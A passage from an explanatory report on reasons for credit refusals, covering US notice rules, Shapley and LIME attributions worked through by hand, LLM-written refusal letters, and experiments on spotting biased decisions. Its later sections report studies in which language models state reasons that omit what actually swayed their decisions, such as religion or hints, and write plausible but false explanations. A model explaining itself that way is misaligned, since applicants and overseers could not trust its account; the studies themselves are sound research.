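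The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a second set of duties for lenders that use a credit agency's report. They must name the agency and tell applicants that they have 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute errors in it. If they used a credit score, they must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the agency's score and don't count as the lender's own reasons for refusing. One letter can therefore contain two lists that a reader could easily confuse.

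In guidance from 2023, CFPB (2024) said that having to explain refusals is meant to deter lenders from discriminating and help expose those that do. The reasons are also meant to help applicants correct lenders' mistakes and improve their credit, so the same short list has to serve both contesting and recourse.

### The guidance on complex models and its withdrawal

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. According to The WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*, the circular also expects lenders that use approximate explanation methods to be able to validate them.

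The 2023 guidance, Circular 2023-03, was about vague reasons. If an algorithm refuses someone credit because of their profession, the bureau thought that giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rules, even if the lender believes that profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods bought.

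CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the bureau withdrew that day. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. The withdrawal notice, CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), doesn't dispute what the documents said about the law.

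The withdrawal did not change the rules on accuracy and on ticking the nearest reason, which come from Regulation B and its commentary. The circulars never imposed legal requirements of their own. The bureau amended other parts of the regulation in 2026, but CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists adverse action notices among the topics it covers. Lenders with complex models must therefore still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawal did remove the bureau's explicit statement that an approximate explanation needs validating, which mattered because most explanations of complex models are approximate.

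Other regulators have not clearly filled the gap. In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets criticised a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group said the framework does not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

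### Finding the reasons in a scorecard

With a scorecard, the lender can compare the applicant's points on each criterion with other people's. If $p_i(x_i)$ is the applicant's points for criterion $i$ and $\bar p_i$ is the average in a comparison group, then

$$\text{shortfall}_i = \bar p_i - p_i(x_i)$$

and the criteria with the largest shortfalls are the main reasons. The commentary accepts two comparison groups: applicants who passed with few or no points to spare, and all applicants. It also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

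Suppose an American lender used the German scorecard and refused Lena because it requires 776 points and she has 754. For four of the criteria, with invented averages, the two methods might give these results:

| Criterion | Lena's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest credit card | 24 | 40 | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| Property loan or guarantee | 0 | 22 | 22 | 25 | 25 |
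| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards | 82 | 92 | 10 | 90 | 8 |
| Time at current address | 63 | 58 | none | 66 | 3 |

Lena's main reason is the missing property loan under the first method and the missing credit card under the second. If the lender instead counted how many points she fell short of the maximum for each factor, the card would again come first, with 57 points, just ahead of the property loan with 55. A letter with several reasons would include both, so the choice of method matters most when the lender gives only one.

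All three calculations use the real scorecard, and none is wrong. They measure how Lena compares with others, not what she would need to change. The sample letter for credit scoring words this suitably, introducing the list as the reasons the applicant did not score well "compared with other applicants".

### Finding the reasons in a complex model

In a tree ensemble, the effect of one item depends on the others, so items have no fixed points to compare. One popular form of feature attribution still divides the result among the items, using Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to explain models in their 2017 method, SHAP.

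The calculation starts with a comparison applicant's data and replaces it with the real applicant's, one item at a time. The effect of each replacement on the model's output can depend on the order of the replacements, so the method averages each item's effect over every possible order.

Anna's three-question tree is small enough to do this by hand. She earns 2,100 euros, has lived at her address for five years and has two loans. The bank accepts the comparison applicant, who earns 3,000 euros, has lived at their address for one year and has one loan. A grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, so the change to divide, from the comparison applicant's result to Anna's, is −1.

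| Order of replacement | Income | Address | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, address, loans | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Income, loans, address | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Address, income, loans | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Address, loans, income | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Loans, income, address | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Loans, address, income | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Average** | **−1/3** | **+1/6** | **−5/6** |

In the top row, Anna's lower income turns the grant into a refusal, because someone with that income and only one year at the address fails the test. Her five years at the address then restore the grant, and her second loan turns it back into a refusal.

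The general formula gives the same averages:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ items, $S$ is a set of items already replaced, and $v(S)$ is the model's output after those replacements. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the items in $S$ come before item $i$. For Anna's loans, the four possible sets contribute −1/3, 0, −1/6 and −1/3, for a total of −5/6.

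The shares always add up to the whole difference between the two applicants. For a scorecard, where the order makes no difference, averaging the shares over a comparison group gives the shortfalls from Lena's table with a minus sign. Shapley values therefore extend a method that the American commentary already accepts, which is a fair argument for using them in these letters. In 2022, Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a version for refusal notices.

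They take more computing, however. Three items give eight combinations to run through the model, and 20 give more than a million. Software for large models therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations or, for tree ensembles, uses shortcuts based on the structure of the trees.

### How income became one of Anna's reasons

From these shares, a lender would probably list two reasons for Anna, her loans and then her income. But a higher income alone would not get her the money, because she has two loans and the bank refuses everyone with two. Income has a share only because it would have mattered to someone with one year at the address and one loan. Anna's path through the tree can also make income look like a reason for her refusal, but it doesn't give income a number.

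The result depends on the comparison applicant. Suppose the bank instead compares her with someone who has one loan, has lived at the same address for five years and earns either 3,000 or 2,100 euros. In both cases, her income no longer makes a difference in any order, so her loans get the full −1.

SHAP usually averages over many comparison people. If half of them resemble the original comparison applicant and the rest resemble the other two, Anna's shares are −11/12 for loans, −1/6 for income and +1/12 for address. Her share for income then depends partly on how many of the bank's other customers moved house recently.

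A bank that sent Anna both reasons might well comply with Regulation B, since it did consider her income. But the commentary has a rule that would help her. If a single factor leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor, and at Anna's bank having two loans is such a factor. Someone who knew the bank's rule could write "number of existing loans". With an ensemble, perhaps nobody at the bank would know that two loans are enough for a refusal, and a share of −5/6 looks like a large contribution rather than a sufficient reason.

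### When attribution methods disagree

The main alternative to SHAP is LIME, the local surrogate method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. In its usual form it finds the weights $w_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy of the person's data, $z_i$ is 1 if item $i$ keeps the person's own value and 0 if it doesn't, $f(z)$ is the model's output, and $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies that are more like the person. One way of calculating SHAP solves the same kind of problem with a particular choice of $\pi$.

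That choice can determine which reasons people receive. The table shows the results of both methods for Anna and for the applicant with the same income and loans but only one year at the address. LIME's altered copies use only values from the original comparison applicant, which keeps the calculation short.

| Method | Anna: loans, income, address | One year at the address: loans, income, address |
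|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −5/6, −1/3, +1/6 | −1/2, −1/2, 0 |
| LIME, all copies count equally | −3/4, −1/4, +1/4 | −1/2, −1/2, 0 |
| LIME, only copies with at most one change | −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

No setting in the table is best for both applicants. The bottom row is the best explanation for Anna but the worst for the other applicant, who would be wrongly told that nothing had mattered. The list of effects that the Bayreuth court ordered would mislead this applicant in the same way. Shapley values at least show that both loans and income counted.

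Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues measured how often such conflicts arise in practice (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). They applied six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets, one of them the German credit data. They compared the most important items from each pair of methods, along with the items' order and sign (for or against), and found that the methods often disagreed.

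Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists and, in a separate online study, asked practitioners what they do when explanations conflict. Many relied on rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they knew. Such rules are a poor basis for a letter with legal consequences, but disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any particular list is false. Two methods can both be correct if they measure slightly different things, as the two scorecard methods did for Lena.

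A lender could reduce the problem by fixing its method and comparison group in advance and disclosing both. Otherwise it can try several methods and groups and send the list that looks most innocent, much as a company can choose among surrogates. The lender could also test each list against the model. If the letter gives loans and income as reasons, the lender can change each one and see whether the decision changes. For Anna, this takes two runs of the model and removes income from the list. The test is a counterfactual, the rival form of explanation from the Finnish case, and a lender can combine it with a list of reasons.

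### What people do with a notice

The strongest argument for American notices is that they direct people to the data. In a study published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers review their credit reports with an expert's help. About 26% found at least one error that could affect their score. After disputes, 21% of participants had a report changed, and 13% had their score change. For about 5%, the correction was large enough that they might get better loan terms.

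These people had not necessarily just been refused credit, and few applicants have an expert to help them. The figures therefore measure how many errors exist rather than how many applicants would find after getting a letter. Still, a free report and a named agency to complain to are more than CK in Austria got for years. If Anna's letter lists her loans, she has a reason to look for the one she repaid last spring.

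It is less clear whether the reasons improve people's finances. In a field experiment with more than 400,000 American student loan borrowers, Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman reminded some of the borrowers that they could look up their credit score. The reminders led to fewer overdue accounts and slightly higher scores. This is encouraging for disclosure in general, but the experiment did not test giving people reasons for a refusal.

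Neither study tested whether rejected applicants understood their letters. Some of the lay people whom Jin and colleagues interviewed mistook bars showing the weight of each factor for advice, and a notice that lists only "income" could be misread the same way. Lenders also need not explain how a factor counted, which makes misreading more likely. An applicant who doesn't know that inquiries lower a score may see "number of recent inquiries" and wonder whether they made too few.

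From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Anna would then see how many loans the bank had counted, as well as that loans mattered.

### Discrimination behind an ordinary reason

Every sample refusal letter to a consumer ends with a notice that federal law prohibits discrimination, along with the name and address of the agency that enforces it. The list of reasons above this notice rarely helps anyone tell whether discrimination occurred. If a lender openly scored people by sex, as the Finnish one did, and sex was a main reason for a refusal, the lender would have to list it and so admit to breaking the law. But a proxy is listed under its own harmless name. For example, "length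 of residence" is on the bureau's checklist, and an immigrant who reads it learns nothing about how the criterion affects other immigrants.

Adding the size of each share would not solve this. In Barach's hiring test, such shares failed to identify the people who had lost out. Also, a model that doesn't use ethnic origin gives it a share of zero, however closely a person's address matches their ethnic origin.

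The duty to give reasons may still discourage discrimination indirectly. A lender has to state its reasons when it refuses credit, and an investigator can later compare them with its files. If the lender refused one applicant for having lived too briefly at the same address but accepted others who had moved just as recently, the investigator can ask why. The applicant can't make that comparison, because a single letter doesn't show how other applicants were treated.

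Evidence of unequal effects also counts for less under the regulation than it used to. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test, which let people challenge a neutral criterion that harmed a protected group without a legitimate justification. Under the earlier commentary, this test could apply to criteria in a credit score. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

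The bureau holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never allowed such claims. The Supreme Court has not ruled on that, though it has allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued over the change on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Unless they win, an immigrant whose letter lists "length of residence" may find it hard to challenge that criterion under the regulation, even with figures showing that it excludes most recent immigrants.

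Such figures will also be harder to get for small businesses. In May 2026 the bureau dropped refusal reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so researchers can't use those reports to compare the reasons given to different groups of owners.

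## Explanations written by language models

An American notice refusing credit may give a reason in three words, such as "length of residence", and few applicants could use a chart of Shapley values. A lender can give the same material to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write a letter or answer the applicant's questions. In most experiments with this approach, another model makes the decision and the language model only puts the reasons into words. A language model can also make the decision itself, but its explanation is then harder to check.

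### How a refusal becomes a letter

Suppose Anna's bank works this way:

1. The decision model refuses her. If the bank still counts a loan she has repaid, the refusal is wrong, and none of the later steps will correct it.
2. An explanation method produces numbers, such as Anna's Shapley values of −5/6 for loans, −1/3 for income and +1/6 for address. The share for income is already misleading.
3. The language model receives her data, the numbers and some instructions, and writes the letter. It may reverse the direction of an effect, misstate a figure, leave out a reason or invent one.
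4. A check compares the letter with the numbers. Usually a second language model lists what the letter says about each item, and a program looks for mismatches. The second model may misread the letter, and the check can't find mistakes in the numbers themselves.

A faithful explanation for Anna would be, "We refused your application because you have two existing loans and we accept at most one. Your income did not affect the result."

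A plausible but false explanation would be: "We refused your application mainly because of your two loans, but also because of your income of 2,100 euros, so a higher income would improve your chances."

The false sentence would probably pass the check, because both figures are correct, both items have negative Shapley values, and they are in the right order. If the letter had also given her address as a reason, the check would have caught the error, because its Shapley value is positive. To catch the mistake about income, the bank would have to rerun its decision model with a higher income.

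### How often the text contradicts the numbers

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured the errors that the third step adds. They trained random forests on four datasets: German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and American law school applicants. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable result. Five language models then explained each result in at most 250 words, using the person's data and the three items with the largest Shapley values.

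| Language model | Correct figures | Correct directions | Correct order | Top three items mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.9% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 99.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 97.0% |

The first three columns use the same formula:

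$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct statements}}{\text{statements the text makes}}$$

A letter that never says whether an item helped or hurt is therefore not penalized on direction. If errors were independent, a letter about three items would get all three directions right 96% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 84% with GPT-4.1 and 36% with GPT-4o mini. These figures are rough because the errors actually cluster around particular values.

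In 86% of the errors in direction, the explanation presented something that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the German data, for example, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour, as did having no current account. Both sound bad, and GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. The two best models did so in 80% to 94% of cases.

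Some explanations contained invented causes. For a third of the students, all three top items pointed towards passing, so none of them explained the bad result. In these cases, two of the models described strengths as risks, and students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

These errors can affect some groups more than others. In the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men were in this range, so the explanations gave the right direction for the most important item for 70% of men but only 37% of women. Hiding an employee's sex from the language model would not solve this, because the error depends on experience.

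Claude Sonnet 4.6 made few such errors, but it told 38% of non-white law school applicants, and 12% of white ones, that their gender and race had played no role. The random forest had not used either as an input, but other inputs could still have acted as proxies, so the reassurance went beyond the evidence. Texts with this reassurance also covered fewer details of the applicant's own case.

### True reasons that leave people refused

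An explanation can be accurate and still omit something the applicant needs. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) examined how 20 language models explained refusals under seven sets of written rules, three for American public benefits and four for access to software. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The explanation by Gemma 4 12B, a small model, mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced its assets and applied again, it would have been refused because of the home.

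Arunkumar's test, like the condition that Izza and colleagues use, checks whether changing only the items that the text cites could lead to approval. On refusals with several reasons, the strongest models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, passed 92% to 99% of the time, while the smallest models, which a bank could run on its own computers, passed 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons, the strongest models averaged 84%. Of the texts that gave one true reason in full, 37% failed.

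The test is also lenient, because a text passes if it mentions the right items, regardless of what it recommends doing about them. When 13 of the models addressed the person directly, following their advice exactly would have worked in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

Van den Bulck and colleagues print one letter that shows the same gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it for a German applicant who wanted a 48-month loan. Every figure, direction and rank in it is correct, and it even tells the applicant that their credit history helped. But it ends by recommending a shorter and smaller loan, and the Shapley values can't show whether that would get the loan approved. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a tree on the same dataset and found an applicant who would have succeeded by asking for slightly more money.

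### What readers did with the explanations

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how a chatbot affects people's decisions. The 306 participants played lenders. Each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. The other groups could also explore explanations, including Shapley values, the smallest change that would reverse the result, and a path through a decision tree. Each of these groups used either a dashboard, one of two chatbots with fixed options, or a chatbot powered by GPT-4 that accepted any question.

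| Group | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Chatbot with fixed options | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Same chatbot, prompting users to check their own reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 11% | 48% | 63% |

People with the GPT-4 chatbot were the most likely to give up correct answers. The difference between them and the dashboard group was statistically significant, but the differences between them and the other chatbot groups could be due to chance. Much of the drop from 57% occurred with any kind of explanation, so the language model probably made an existing problem worse. The differences in final accuracy could also be due to chance, although the GPT-4 group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the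 group that saw only the advice.

To test understanding, the researchers asked participants which three items had mattered most to their decision and compared the answers with the Shapley values. The GPT-4 group did worst of the four groups that received explanations. The test is imperfect, since someone who rightly disagreed with the model might also name other items. According to the study's summary, chatbots can improve understanding, but no test in the study showed a significant improvement over the dashboard.

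The GPT-4 group did not rate its explanations as significantly clearer or more useful than the other groups rated theirs, and did not report more trust. A bank that only surveyed its customers would therefore have missed the problem. Anna has a stronger reason to question a refusal than a paid participant has to question advice about a stranger.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than GPT-4, to write texts for seven charts, one of them about credit risk. They showed the charts to 128 people with and without the texts. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The study did not test whether people understood the charts correctly, and the extra trust is an improvement only if the predictions are trustworthy.

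*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which deceptive explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones. Better language models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

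### Follow-up questions and the reader's own language

The best argument for using language models is that readers need different explanations. In Truss and colleagues' experiment, people who rarely used explanation tools gained the most, at least by their own ratings. Lay participants in *ContextualSHAP* (2025) found Shapley values easiest to understand when a language model added text written for their situation, and some valued getting it in their native language. That could have mattered in Rotterdam, where people with poor Dutch were more likely to be flagged. The legal experts State and colleagues questioned also wanted plain text beside the charts.

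Follow-up questions are useful only if the chatbot can run the decision model. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) contains an invented conversation in which a refused applicant asks what would happen with a higher income. The applicant gets the true but unhelpful reply that the outcome would still depend on how income interacts with other factors. A chatbot that could run the model at Anna's bank could test an income of 3,000 euros and tell her that she would still be refused.

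Even a connected chatbot may leave a misunderstanding uncorrected. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an application for a higher credit limit. The participants correctly read what the explanations showed, but also drew conclusions the explanations couldn't support. One saw that three items had counted against the applicant and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them", which would mean that Anna should take out more loans.

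The participants then questioned a chatbot that used a language model to choose a suitable explanation and ran the real explanation method to produce it. The chatbot often failed to correct them because it answered the new question without telling them what was wrong with their earlier conclusion. One participant still believed that the items in a counterfactual explanation must be the most important, even after seeing a separate chart of importance.

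Xuan and colleagues therefore built a version that first says what the current explanation can't show and why, then gives one that can. In a test with 316 people, this version significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. For Anna, such a chatbot might say: "This chart shows that your income counted against you, but not that a higher income would have changed the result. I tested that, and it would not have."

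### Templates, checks and links to the data

A bank could avoid most wording errors with fixed templates. Its staff would write a sentence such as "You have [number] existing loans, and we accept at most [limit]", and ordinary software would fill in the figures. A lawyer could approve each sentence once. The software can't say a figure was too low when it was too high unless the template is wrong, but it can't answer a question that nobody foresaw. For a rule as simple as the one at Anna's bank, a template seems the better choice for the letter, and a language model could still translate the letter or answer questions.

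If the bank needs freer text, it can automatically check each draft against the numbers. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model lists the claims in the draft, and another turns any mismatches into instructions for correcting it. The first step is fairly reliable. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 completely correct. But the check would still miss the false sentence about Anna's income.

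It is better to check whether the advice would work. Arunkumar had GPT-6 Luna rate explanations, some of which cited enough for the person to get approval and some of which did not. Luna rated a working explanation above a failing one about 62% of the time when asked whether the reasons were correct, and 97% of the time when asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed. Guessing would give 50%. A bank can check this without a language model, though, by running the decision model on the proposed change.

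Omissions are easier to prevent than to detect. Telling models to name every rule behind a refusal helped all 14 open models that had much room for improvement. When Arunkumar gave three small models the full list of reasons, their texts passed the test 95% of the time on average. The bank can compute such a list for a single decision tree with the algorithms of Izza and colleagues, but it may not have a complete one for an ensemble.

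The letter could also link each statement to the record behind it. Beside "two existing loans", Anna would see the lender, date and balance of each loan, and could notice that she repaid one of them last spring. Neither a perfect template nor a check against the Shapley values would reveal that error in the record.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that giving points both for and against an answer made people less likely to believe wrong answers, including people who could not solve the problem themselves. A letter to Anna could mention that the bank did not consider her ten years of punctual repayments, though a bank might leave this out because she could use it to dispute the decision.

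Better language models solve part of the problem but reduce applicants' privacy. The most faithful models in the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues run on outside companies' computers, so a bank that uses them has to send those companies details of an applicant's finances. A bank that keeps the data in-house by using a small model may send its customers less accurate letters.

### When the language model makes the decision

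If the language model itself decides on a loan, there may be no separate list of numbers to compare its explanation with. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is also an output and may leave out something that influenced the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a clear standard, which is that the explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor changed the decision.

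Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 invented loan applications. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads a few applications and proposes traits that might affect decisions, such as religion or a formal writing style.
2. For each trait, it writes two versions of an application that are meant to differ only in that trait.
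3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. The researchers count the pairs in which the decisions differ, and check whether they lean in one direction more than chance would explain.
5. They look at whether the reasoning in those pairs cites the trait. If it does so in at most 30% of cases, they count the influence as unmentioned.

In one pair, two versions of an application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and approved the other, reasoning that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The rejected applicant would have read a financial reason with accurate figures. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the texts where the decision had changed.

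Five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points in the loan task, usually without mentioning sex. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by up to 4.8 points. Proficiency could easily act as a proxy for origin, as language did in Rotterdam.

Arcuschin and colleagues, who tested models from 2025, point out that the paired applications may differ in unintended ways and that some of the unmentioned influences may be legitimate. But when they secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method detected the bias in 85% of cases. Even when a model mentions a trait, that doesn't show whether the trait influenced its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics, sometimes to say that they were irrelevant to the loan.

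Language models' explanations can omit what influenced their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the correct answer was always "A". Language models then chose "A" more often and justified it with other reasons. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only about 25% of the time. A similar test, *Lie to Me* (2026), found that models mentioned hints at average rates from about 40% to 75%, depending on the model. The rate also depended on the type of hint. It was about a third for hints that appealed to consistency and nearly three quarters for hints about grading.

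Larger models seem to be better at saying what would change their decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, and larger models' edits worked more often. However, one way of prompting made the edits look more sensible to people while making them less faithful.

The Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure a company "actually applied", and a language model's stated reasoning is weak evidence of that. If such a model refused Anna's application and cited her two loans, the bank could at least test that reason by resubmitting the application with one loan. An influence the model doesn't mention is harder to find from a single case. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a different result for Anna under another name might be due to chance. Arcuschin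 and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of pairs to distinguish an influence from chance. Anna could not run that test, though a bank or regulator could.

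## Experiments in which people look for unfair decisions

Someone can understand an explanation and still not notice that the decision was discriminatory. Experiments on this subject measure several things, which researchers often merge:

- whether a decision or a system seems fair to people
- whether they are right about that
- what they then do, such as overruling the decision

Feeling fairly treated, noticing discrimination and acting on it don't always go together. Anna might feel fairly treated by a bank that discriminates, because its letter was clear and friendly. A bank employee might see that a model marks women down and approve its refusals anyway.

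### What one refusal can reveal

In the Finnish case, a single counterfactual showed that the lender scored people by sex. A rule that harms a group without referring to it is much harder to notice.

Anna's bank requires applicants to have at most one existing loan and either an income of 2,500 euros a month or three years at the same address. Suppose 1,000 immigrants and 1,000 other people apply. Both groups have the same incomes and numbers of loans, but only a quarter of the immigrants have lived at their address for three years, compared with three quarters of the others.

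| | Immigrants | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Refused: two or more loans | 200 | 200 |
| Accepted: high enough income | 320 | 320 |
| Accepted: lower income, but long enough at the address | 120 | 360 |
| Refused: lower income and too short a time at the address | 360 | 120 |
| **Acceptance rate** | **44%** | **68%** |

The immigrants' rate is about 65% of the other group's, well below the American 80% rule of thumb. But the 360 immigrants and 120 other people in the fourth row all get the same letter, and a test that changed only an immigrant's origin would also find no difference. The disparity between the groups is visible only in the totals, which the letters don't include.

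Comparing results with friends would not help much. If ten immigrants and ten other applicants compared results, the immigrants would have at least as many acceptances as the others about 19% of the time, by chance. Even the full table doesn't show whether the rule is justified. Judging that would require repayment records, which the bank doesn't have for the people it refused.

### Explanations that mention race

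In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues asked 160 American crowd workers to judge a model that predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. Half saw a model that counted being Black against a defendant, and the other half saw a version the researchers had corrected so that race had almost no weight. Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. In two of the six, the defendant's race had changed the uncorrected model's prediction.

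The explanations came in four styles. Two were global: the weight of each item in the model, and the share of people with each characteristic who had reoffended. The other two were local: the changes that would have reversed the prediction, and the outcomes of people with identical data.

Participants rated the uncorrected model as less fair and gave lower ratings to cases in which race had changed the prediction. Local explanations made the difference between these cases and the others clearer than global ones did. Counterfactuals made it clearest by stating that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction, which one participant called "racial profiling".

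However, a third of the participants, who had the same information as everyone else, considered race a fair or neutral factor and did not rate the uncorrected model lower. People who already trusted machine learning found predictions even fairer when they got a global explanation. This effect was about the same whether or not the researchers had corrected the model, so the explanation did not make these people better at judging the system.

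The cases also show a limit of counterfactuals. Changing a person's race would have changed the prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 people in the test data, although the uncorrected model used race for everyone. A counterfactual for any of the others would not have mentioned race. Dodge and colleagues deliberately showed participants many more cases in which race changed the prediction than a random sample would have included.

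### When the bias works through a proxy

A later experiment also measured what people did. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 American crowd workers predicted, with an AI's help, whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The researchers gave each applicant in a set of real loan records an invented sex and trained the AI to favour men. Some participants worked with an AI that used the applicant's sex, and others with one that used the applicant's college and gave lower scores to those who had attended a women's college.

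Each participant first judged ten applicants. The AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. A difference of one person is little evidence of bias, so participants would have to find any bias in the explanation, if they had one. The explanation was a bar chart of how much each item had counted for or against the applicant. The table compares the results with and without the chart.

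| Effect of the chart | AI used sex | AI used college |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness between the sexes (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11* |
| Rating of how predictable the AI was (1 to 5) | +0.14* | +0.69 |
| Share of women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Share of men accepted | −4 points* | 0 points* |

\* Could be due to chance.

People noticed the bias when the chart listed sex, but not when it listed a college. In the college version they felt better able to predict the AI's decisions, but were no better at seeing that it disadvantaged women. People who generally trusted AI were especially likely to consider that version fair. Some participants also adopted the AI's assessment of the colleges, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

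More surprisingly, the last two rows show that participants accepted fewer women with the chart, even when they had recognised that the AI was unfair to women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people rationalise a prediction instead of challenging it. The scoring may account for part of this, because a "neutral" answer counted as agreement with the AI, and some people who had noticed the bias answered that way. Participants who wanted to be accurate also had a reason to follow the AI, since the researchers had made late repayment more common among the women in the data.

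The researchers then told everyone that the AI's acceptance rate for women was about 65% of its rate for men. Some participants in the college version also learned which colleges were mostly for women. After another ten applicants, those who had the chart and both facts rated the AI 0.66 points less fair than before and accepted 10 percentage points more women. Those who had both facts but no chart rated it 0.42 points less fair, but their 8-percentage-point rise in acceptances of women could be due to chance.

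This supports giving people group figures, although the benefit was limited. People who received the chart and both facts treated women and men no more equally than people who received neither the chart nor the facts. The facts seem mainly to have undone the harm from the chart.

Overruling an AI more often can make decisions less fair. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues in which people who saw protected characteristics in an explanation found the AI less fair. Those who found it less fair overruled it more often, including in cases where this made the decisions less fair.

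### A dashboard for finding the worst-off group

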